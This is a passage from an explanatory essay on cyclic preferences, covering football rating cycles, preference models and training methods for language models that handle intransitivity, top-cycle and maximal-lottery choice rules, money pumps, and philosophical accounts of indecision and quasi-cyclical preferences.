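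They also applied the method to the 2022–23 season of English Premier League football, in which each of 20 teams played every other team twice. As a score for each match they used the difference in expected goals, which measures the quality of each side's chances. The data did not fit a pure ranking (p < 0.001), and the method selected three triangles. From the published estimates we can work out which of these are cycles in who is expected to beat whom:

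- Aston Villa beat Brighton, Brighton beat West Ham, and West Ham beat Aston Villa.
- Chelsea beat Liverpool, Liverpool beat Manchester United, and Manchester United beat Chelsea.
- Manchester City beat both Leeds and Leicester, and Leeds beat Leicester.

The last triangle is not a cycle. Manchester City were so strong that the cyclic part changed only their expected margins, as in the example with scores of 3, 3 and 3.

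Each pair of teams played only two matches, so the evidence for these particular triangles is weak. Singh and Davidov's simulations show that the method often misses the right triangles when there are few comparisons, and a standard alternative, the LASSO, selected none. They estimate that someone who knew about the triangles could gain 19.5 units by betting one unit on each pair of teams against a bookmaker who assumed a pure ranking. But this estimate depends on the fitted model being true, and more than half of the gain comes from one pairing, Leicester and Manchester City.

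### Learning both parts for language models

The General Preference Model gave each answer from a language model a vector and used a rotation to calculate pairwise scores. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add an ordinary reward to the vector. Their *Hybrid Reward-Cyclic* model scores answer x against answer y as

r(x) − r(y) + v(x)ᵀ W v(y),

where r is the reward and W is a skew-symmetric matrix that plays the part of the rotation. A further part of the model adjusts the weight of the vector term for each prompt.

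Two-dimensional vectors can't represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle, just as they couldn't place home below the traveller's three cities. A high enough reward for the best answer solves this problem. Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four answers per prompt, where one answer beat the other three, which formed a cycle. The models learned to recognise the best answer first and the cycle afterwards, except for the General Preference Model with two-dimensional vectors, which never learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned faster and reached a higher accuracy than the General Preference Model with four-dimensional vectors.

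The results on ordinary data were closer. Huang and colleagues trained each kind of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four answers:

| Model | Average accuracy, 2-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Vector only, 2 dimensions | 55.32% | 70.08% |
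| Vector only, 4 dimensions | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Reward and vector, 2 dimensions | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Reward and vector, 4 dimensions | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The combined model did best at both sizes, but only by 1.23 and 0.85 percentage points. Changing details of the model mattered almost as much. Removing the limit on the length of the vectors raised the larger four-dimensional model from 70.67 to 71.25 per cent, which is above every figure in the table, but lowered the two-dimensional one from 70.95 to 69.98. Huang and colleagues highlight questions with several equally good answers, on which the larger model scored 74.51 per cent against 73.53 for the reward alone. Those percentages match 76 and 75 correct answers out of 102, so the difference may be a single question.

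They also used the model to train a language model in several rounds. In round t, the reward part is multiplied by 1 + 1/√t and the vector part by 1 − 1/√t, so the first round uses only the ranking, and by the third the weights are about 1.58 and 0.42. With the smaller preference model as the judge, the trained model reached a win rate of 46.8 per cent on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 42.1 per cent for training with vectors only and 40.9 per cent with rewards only. On AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length, it reached 44.75 per cent, 1.75 points more than with fixed weights. This is encouraging, because the General Preference Model had done worse than a plain reward model after such a correction. But changing the weights gradually didn't always help. With the larger preference model, fixed weights scored higher in the second round on MT-Bench, a test of longer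 conversations (8.42 against 8.14).

The model may not separate a ranking from a cyclic remainder. The vector term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, some answers win more than they lose on that term alone. Huang and colleagues report that the average was about (0.13, −0.51) in one trained model and accept that the vectors may contain part of the ranking.

For any given set of answers, we can correct this after training. If m is the average vector, then

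v(x)ᵀ W v(y) = h(x) − h(y) + (v(x) − m)ᵀ W (v(y) − m), where h(x) = v(x)ᵀ W m.

Here h is a hidden utility function, which we can add to the reward. The vectors in the last term now average to zero, so that term is purely cyclic, and r + h is the least-squares utility function for those answers. A different set of answers would have a different average and could give a different ranking, as the extra trips to Cardiff did.

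## Choosing when every option is beaten by another

Suppose the traveller keeps her cyclic preferences and has to book one of the three cities today. The usual advice is to choose an option to which she prefers no other, but as Bar-Hillel and Margalit note, a cyclically ordered set of three has no best member. Schwartz (2018), in *Social Rationality*, describes the traditional view that a rational individual always makes a most preferred choice, while a society with cyclic preferences can't. The traveller is an individual, but her cyclic preferences prevent her from making a most preferred choice too.

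She could try comparing the cities two at a time and keeping the winner. If she starts with Amsterdam and Bangkok, Amsterdam wins and then loses to Cardiff. If she starts with Bangkok and Cardiff, Bangkok wins and then loses to Amsterdam. Whichever city she leaves until last wins, so a travel agent who controls the order of the comparisons can send her to any of the three.

### The smallest set that beats everything else

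One option *beats* another if the traveller prefers it, and we assume for simplicity that no two options tie. A rule associated with the political scientist Thomas Schwartz allows her to choose anything from the *top cycle*, the smallest set of options whose members beat everything outside the set. (With ties, Schwartz's version can be smaller, because it requires only that nothing outside the set beats a member.) If one option beats all the others, it is the only member of the top cycle, and the rule agrees with the usual advice. If she can also stay at home, which she likes less than any of the three cities, the top cycle contains the cities but not home.

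Every finite menu has a top cycle, the smallest nonempty set that meets the condition that each member beats every option outside the set. The whole menu meets the condition, since nothing lies outside it. If two sets met the condition and each contained an option that the other lacked, those two options would have to beat each other, which is impossible. So for any two sets that meet the condition, one lies inside the other, and because the menu is finite, one set must be the smallest.

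Each member of the top cycle also has something in its favor, because it beats every other option on the menu, either directly or through a chain of preferences. If some option X beats Amsterdam, for example, then Amsterdam beats another option that beats X, perhaps after several more steps.

But these chains can let in very poor options. Suppose the tenant who prefers the flat that wins on most criteria views a fourth flat, J, and rescores all four flats from 1 to 4:

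| Flat | Light | Quiet | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| J | 1 | 3 | 2 |

As before, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Flat C is better than J on every criterion, and B also beats J. But J beats A on quiet and location, so A, B and C don't all beat every flat outside their group. The top cycle therefore contains all four flats, and the rule allows the tenant to rent J when she could have C.

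The rule can also let the traveller waste money. In the first money pump, her preferences formed a cycle of four options, including both Amsterdam and Amsterdam less £3. If all four are on the menu, all four are in the top cycle, so the rule allows her to pay £3 for a ticket she could have for free.

A stricter rule avoids both results by permitting only options that no other option covers. An option x *covers* y if x beats y and everything that y beats. Flat C covers J because C beats both J and A, the only flat that J beats. Amsterdam covers Amsterdam less £3 for the same reason. The rule leaves the tenant with A, B and C. It always permits at least one option. If x covers y, then x beats more options than y does, so nothing covers an option that beats the most.

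Neither rule helps the traveller choose between her three cities, because each city beats one of the others and loses to the other. To go further, we need either to know how strong her preferences are or to let her choose at random.

### Choosing at random

A *maximal lottery* is a random choice among the options, with probabilities set so that she prefers no other option or lottery to it. Fishburn's rule scores one lottery against another by averaging the pairwise scores of options drawn independently from each. A lottery p is maximal if it scores at least zero against every option, because its score against any other lottery is an average of those scores.

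The proof that a maximal lottery exists treats the table of scores as a game. Two players each name an option at the same moment. If the first names x and the second names y, the second pays the first φ(x, y). Each may choose at random. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that for any finite table of payments there are a number v and two lotteries, p and q, such that

φ(p, y) ≥ v for every option y, and

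φ(x, q) ≤ v for every option x.

So the first player can guarantee an average of at least v, and the second can prevent the first from getting more.

Since φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x), any lottery scores zero against itself. If we average the first line over options y drawn from p, we get φ(p, p) ≥ v, so v is at most zero. If we average the second over options x drawn from q, we get φ(q, q) ≤ v, so v is at least zero. Hence v is zero, and p scores at least zero against every option.

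Take the traveller whose scores are 3 for Amsterdam over Bangkok, 2 for Bangkok over Cardiff and 1 for Cardiff over Amsterdam. If her lottery gives the cities the probabilities a, b and c, it must satisfy

c − 3b ≥ 0 (against Amsterdam)

3a − 2c ≥ 0 (against Bangkok)

2b − a ≥ 0 (against Cardiff).

Together these give 3a ≥ 2c ≥ 6b ≥ 3a, so the three quantities must be equal. Then a is 2b and c is 3b, and since the probabilities add up to 1, a = 1/3, b = 1/6 and c = 1/2. The lottery scores exactly zero against each city:

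1/2 − 3 × 1/6 = 0

3 × 1/3 − 2 × 1/2 = 0

2 × 1/6 − 1/3 = 0.

Cardiff gets the largest share, although the least-squares ranking put Amsterdam first and Cardiff in a tie for last. Each city's share is proportional to the score between the other two, so Cardiff's depends on how much she prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok. If that score rose from 3 to 30, Cardiff's probability would rise to 10/11 and Amsterdam's would fall to 2/33. A stronger preference for Amsterdam over Bangkok would therefore make her less likely to go to Amsterdam, which seems perverse. This happens because Bangkok now loses so badly to Amsterdam that the lottery must almost exclude it, and without Bangkok, Cardiff beats Amsterdam. Someone who thinks of the scores as measuring how good each city is will still find this hard to accept, because a maximal lottery balances the options against each other and doesn't favour the one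 with the biggest wins.

A maximal lottery does avoid two faults of the earlier methods. If each of the tenant's preferences has a score of 1, her maximal lottery gives A, B and C a one-third chance each and J no chance. If the travel agent splits Cardiff into three identical trips, those trips can share Cardiff's one-half chance while the chances of Amsterdam and Bangkok stay the same. The same split reversed the least-squares order of Amsterdam and Bangkok.

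### After the draw

The traveller prefers nothing else to the lottery, but if it gives her a ticket to Cardiff, she will prefer Bangkok. She will then be as willing as she was before the lottery to pay a dealer £1 to swap. Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, finds the same instability in majority voting, where for any choice from a cycle, some voters can reject it in favour of one they like more.

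The traveller's lottery is unbeaten although every outcome in it is beaten. This can't happen to someone who maximises expected utility. A lottery is unbeaten for her only if all its possible outcomes tie for best, so she has no reason to exchange the one she gets.

The lottery scores zero against each city, so she is indifferent between keeping Cardiff and drawing again, and she won't pay for repeated draws. But to refuse a direct swap for Bangkok, she must treat the draw as binding. This is resolute choice again, and it has the same difficulty, because she acts against a present preference. She doesn't need such resolve if the ticket can't be exchanged.

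The objection is also weaker when the probabilities describe how often to choose each option over many occasions. If the traveller goes away six times, she might go to Amsterdam twice, Bangkok once and Cardiff three times. A canteen that must please people with conflicting tastes could rotate its menu in the same way. Every meal would still be beaten by another, but the canteen would not have to justify choosing only one.

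### Mixtures of answers from a language model

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, each with some probability, so it is in effect a lottery over answers. If people's preferences between the answers form a cycle, a developer can try to train the model towards a mixture that no other mixture beats.

The General Preference Model, described earlier, supplies pairwise scores for such training. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) explains the training method that Zhang and colleagues paired with it. The method compares each answer with several answers from an opponent model and averages the scores. It then adjusts the model being trained so that the logarithm of each answer's change in probability follows its average score. Answers that beat the opponent on average become more common. The opponent can be the current version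 of the model being trained.

With the traveller's scores of 3, 2 and 1, if the mixture starts out equal, Amsterdam gains at first because it has the highest average score. As Amsterdam becomes more common, Cardiff starts to win more often, and then Bangkok does. Simple updates like these may keep circling, but if the steps are small enough, the average mixture over many rounds comes close to a maximal lottery.

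Umer and colleagues change how training uses the scores. Their preference model uses three pairs of entries per answer, each with its own score. The language model produces eight new answers to each prompt. For each pair of entries, the method averages each answer's score against the other seven, then rescales the averages so that all three pairs have the same spread. It adds the three results with weights that depend on the prompt, and makes answers with above-average totals more likely. If the differences between answers become concentrated in one pair, a monitor reduces that pair's weight and keeps the language model closer to its starting point. This is meant to stop the language model from improving its score on one aspect of quality, such as length, while getting worse on others.

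Umer and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and compared its answers with GPT-4-turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0. When trained with an 8-billion-parameter preference model, it won 56.51 per cent of the time after a correction for length. Similar training with a single-number reward reached 41.92 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues' vector method reached 38.98 per cent, with answers twice as long. Umer and colleagues' lead over the single-number reward is much larger than the advantage vectors had in the earlier experiments.

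It doesn't show that cycles were responsible, though. The separate rescaling and the monitor could improve training even if people's preferences formed a perfect ranking. Within one group of answers, averaging each answer's scores against the others produces a ranking, and if three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same margin, all their averages are zero. Rescaling can also change the mixture at which training settles. For example, an answer that gains 1 from one pair of entries and loses 1 on another has a total of zero. If the two pairs have different spreads, the gain and loss no longer cancel after rescaling. So the method uses scores from the theory of cyclic preferences but needn't lead to a maximal lottery.

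### Rules with memory

These rules don't cover what the traveller should do when a dealer makes one offer after another. She might protect herself by remembering her past trades and never taking back a ticket she has given up. In the first money pump, she would swap Amsterdam for Cardiff and Cardiff for Bangkok, paying £1 each time, and then refuse to return to Amsterdam. A *cycle detector*, which stops her when the next trade would complete a loop, has the same effect.

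This limits her losses, because with three cities she can make at most two trades. But she ends up with Bangkok and is £2 poorer, although she would rather have kept Amsterdam. The same happens in a loop of any length, since the starting option always beats the last option before the return. The rule also fails against Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, in which she pays £1 to end the offers. None of those offers would take her back to a ticket she had given up, so the rule never applies.

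She does better with the stricter rule that protected the tenant with incomplete preferences. That rule forbids choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. In the pump with a payment to end the offers, she would reach the final offer, Cardiff, only after turning down Bangkok. Cardiff is worse than Bangkok, so she would have to refuse it and keep Amsterdam. If she foresees this, she refuses both Bangkok and the first payment, and keeps Amsterdam without paying anything. Like a resolute person, though, she must act against her preference at the last offer.

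When preferences are cyclic, this rule can also leave her with no permitted choice. Suppose she has paid £1 to swap Amsterdam for Cardiff, then refused to pay another £1 for Bangkok. The dealer now offers her Amsterdam for a second pound. The rule permits neither option, because keeping Cardiff is worse than taking Bangkok would have been, and buying back Amsterdam is worse than having kept it. She needs a further rule for such cases, and the obvious one is to keep what she has.

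Staying put is easier to defend if the traveller's preferences aren't cyclic. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield (2013) responds to Temkin and Rachels by suggesting that rational agents may regard some options as incommensurate in value, and may reasonably use a heuristic of keeping the status quo. Someone who can't compare Cardiff with Amsterdam can keep Amsterdam without acting against a preference, which the traveller can't do.

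One could argue that a traveller who never goes back has no cycle. Her behaviour depends on her history as well as on the ticket in her hand, so perhaps her real options are larger *states*, each made up of her present ticket and an ordered list of the tickets she held before. Only one series of trades leads to each state, so the states form a branching tree. If we give the first state on each tree a utility of 0, then add 1 for each trade she would accept and subtract 1 for each she would refuse, we get a utility function that fits all her decisions about trades.

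The list must keep the order in which she gave up the tickets. If the state includes only which tickets she has given up, then holding Bangkok after giving up Amsterdam and Cardiff is the same state whichever of the two went first. Different routes can then lead to the same state, and if we go through everything she would accept or refuse, her choices form a cycle again, this time of twelve states.

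With the full list, a utility function always exists, but this is uninteresting because any pattern of accepting and refusing, even one settled by tossing coins, fits some assignment of numbers to a branching tree. As when we describe options more finely to remove cycles, we have to ask whether the traveller cares about the new details, and so whether she would mind if we erased her record of past trades. Someone who enjoys new places might mind, because she would lose track of where she had been, and the larger states would then describe what she wants. The traveller keeps the record only to protect her money. On the revealed preference view, her preferences are acyclic because her choices are. If preferences are judgements, she still judges each city worse than another and has adopted a policy that stops her from acting on one of those judgements.

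### Cycles as indecision

Sandmann challenges the usual emphasis on exploitation with an example that involves no dealer. Sophie, a student, must choose a major. She prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She will choose only once, so nobody can lead her around the cycle. She could ignore philosophy and choose political science over physics, but this seems unsatisfactory because it leaves out a comparison that she considers relevant.

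According to Sandmann, the student can't justify any choice to herself. No subject qualifies if she requires one that is at least as good as every other, or even just one that no other beats. She is *provisionally* undecided if she can later resolve this problem to her own satisfaction, and *solidly* undecided if she can't. She could resolve it by lowering her standard of justification or by discovering that she prefers mathematics to all three subjects. She could also learn that philosophy majors can take courses on quantum theory, the topic that attracted her to physics, and so come to prefer philosophy to both alternatives.

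Indifference and incomparability can also cause indecision, but they pose different problems from a cycle. If Sophie were indifferent between the subjects, she could justify choosing any of them. If she found them incomparable, she would not prefer any subject to another, but she would still need some other justification for her choice. With a cycle, she prefers another subject to whichever one she chooses. A cycle also needs at least three options, while indifference and incomparability can arise between two.

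Choosing at random may settle what Sophie does without giving her a justification for it. She might accept a draw because having no major would be worse. But if she is solidly undecided, she will object that a draw gives up on the justification she wanted. Sandmann compares two extreme characters. One always acts on the strongest desire of the moment and never considers whether the choice makes sense overall. The other commits herself to following a coin toss or an oracle. Sandmann thinks both lack a valuable kind of control over themselves that comes from making up one's own mind, even if random choice would give them better results. Noticing a cycle can support this control by prompting further thought, as it led Sophie to find out about the courses on quantum theory.

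Sandmann accepts that this interpretation is compatible with the charge of irrationality. Someone who acts on a cycle over a series of trades may be irrational, while someone who can't act on it is undecided. A standard of rationality has to allow an outsider to tell rational people from irrational ones, so it is a problem if anyone can escape criticism by redescribing her options. This is less of a problem for indecision, which depends on the person's own perspective. If a new description leaves Sophie satisfied with her choice, she is no longer undecided.

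Sandmann explains well why a cycle is troubling even without a dealer, but Sophie still has to register for a subject. If she refuses to choose until she has a full justification, she ends up with no major, and presumably she prefers any of the three subjects to that. So by her own standard, refusing to choose is no easier to justify than choosing physics. The top-cycle rule fits her position better, because it excludes having no major and permits any of the three subjects. She would have to accept a weaker kind of justification, but none of her options has the stronger kind.

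### One outcome under two descriptions

A person may also seem to have opposite preferences about the same two outcomes. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical* and argues that they can be rational. In his example from Shakespeare, Macbeth would rather fulfill his duty to King Duncan than murder him, but would also rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution. Macbeth knows that fulfilling his duty and backing away are the same outcome, in which Duncan lives, and that murdering the king and taking the throne are also the same outcome.

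Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, explains Bermúdez's reasoning. Bermúdez thinks that people's preferences are about outcomes under a description, or *frame*, and that some reasons have force only within a frame. He thinks it can be rational to use several frames for a complicated situation, as long as they don't contradict each other or rest on false beliefs. A person who does justice to all the reasons may then have conflicting preferences.

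One reply is that Macbeth has conflicting desires and forms a preference by weighing them. Bermúdez answers that Macbeth can't always weigh them together, because stepping outside a frame weakens the reasons that belong to it. Dohrn objects that even if this is true, it shows only that some reasons can't influence an overall preference, not that Macbeth has two preferences.

They also disagree about the evidence. Macbeth kills Duncan deliberately, which suggests that he prefers to. Bermúdez takes his later remorse as a sign that he also had the opposite preference all along. But Macbeth may have changed his mind after the murder, or may still have the conflicting desires he had before it. So we can't tell from his remorse alone which account is right.

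Dohrn's main objection relies on a distinction between preferences that are rational as a response to a person's situation and preferences that are rational as a guide to what she does. His example is Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, who must decide whether to give himself up to save a man facing punishment in his place. If he does, the town that depends on him will suffer, and so will Fantine and her child. Valjean reasonably responds by spending a night looking at the choice in different ways. But if he ends the night preferring each course to the other under some description, his preferences can't guide his choice. Dohrn concludes that quasi-cyclical preferences are rational at most as a response.

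Bermúdez's practical examples face a similar difficulty. Someone tempted by $10 today instead of $11 tomorrow can think of waiting as resisting temptation, and so come to prefer it. In another example, two people are in a car stuck in snow, and each would do best if the other dug alone, but if they think as a team, they both prefer to dig together. Dohrn agrees that a new frame can help in both cases, but it helps by replacing the old preference. A person who kept both preferences would be no closer to a decision. He sees a stronger case for keeping both in disputes such as the one over gun control. To understand the other side, a person may have to accept for a while that regulation is both interference and a safety measure, and respond to the reasons that come with each description.

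If we count each framed outcome as a separate option, Macbeth has four options and no cycle, and a utility function can represent his preferences. But he still has to choose whether Duncan lives or dies, however he frames the outcome. The methods for coping with ordinary cycles don't help him much either. A pairwise score can't be positive for both outcomes, so we have no table from which to calculate a maximal lottery. We could combine the scores from different frames into one, but that would give Macbeth the overall preference that Bermúdez says he may be unable to form. If we simply say that each outcome beats the other, a rule like the top cycle permits both. Sophie can reasonably accept that any of her three subjects would do, but permitting both outcomes doesn't help Macbeth decide whether to murder the king.
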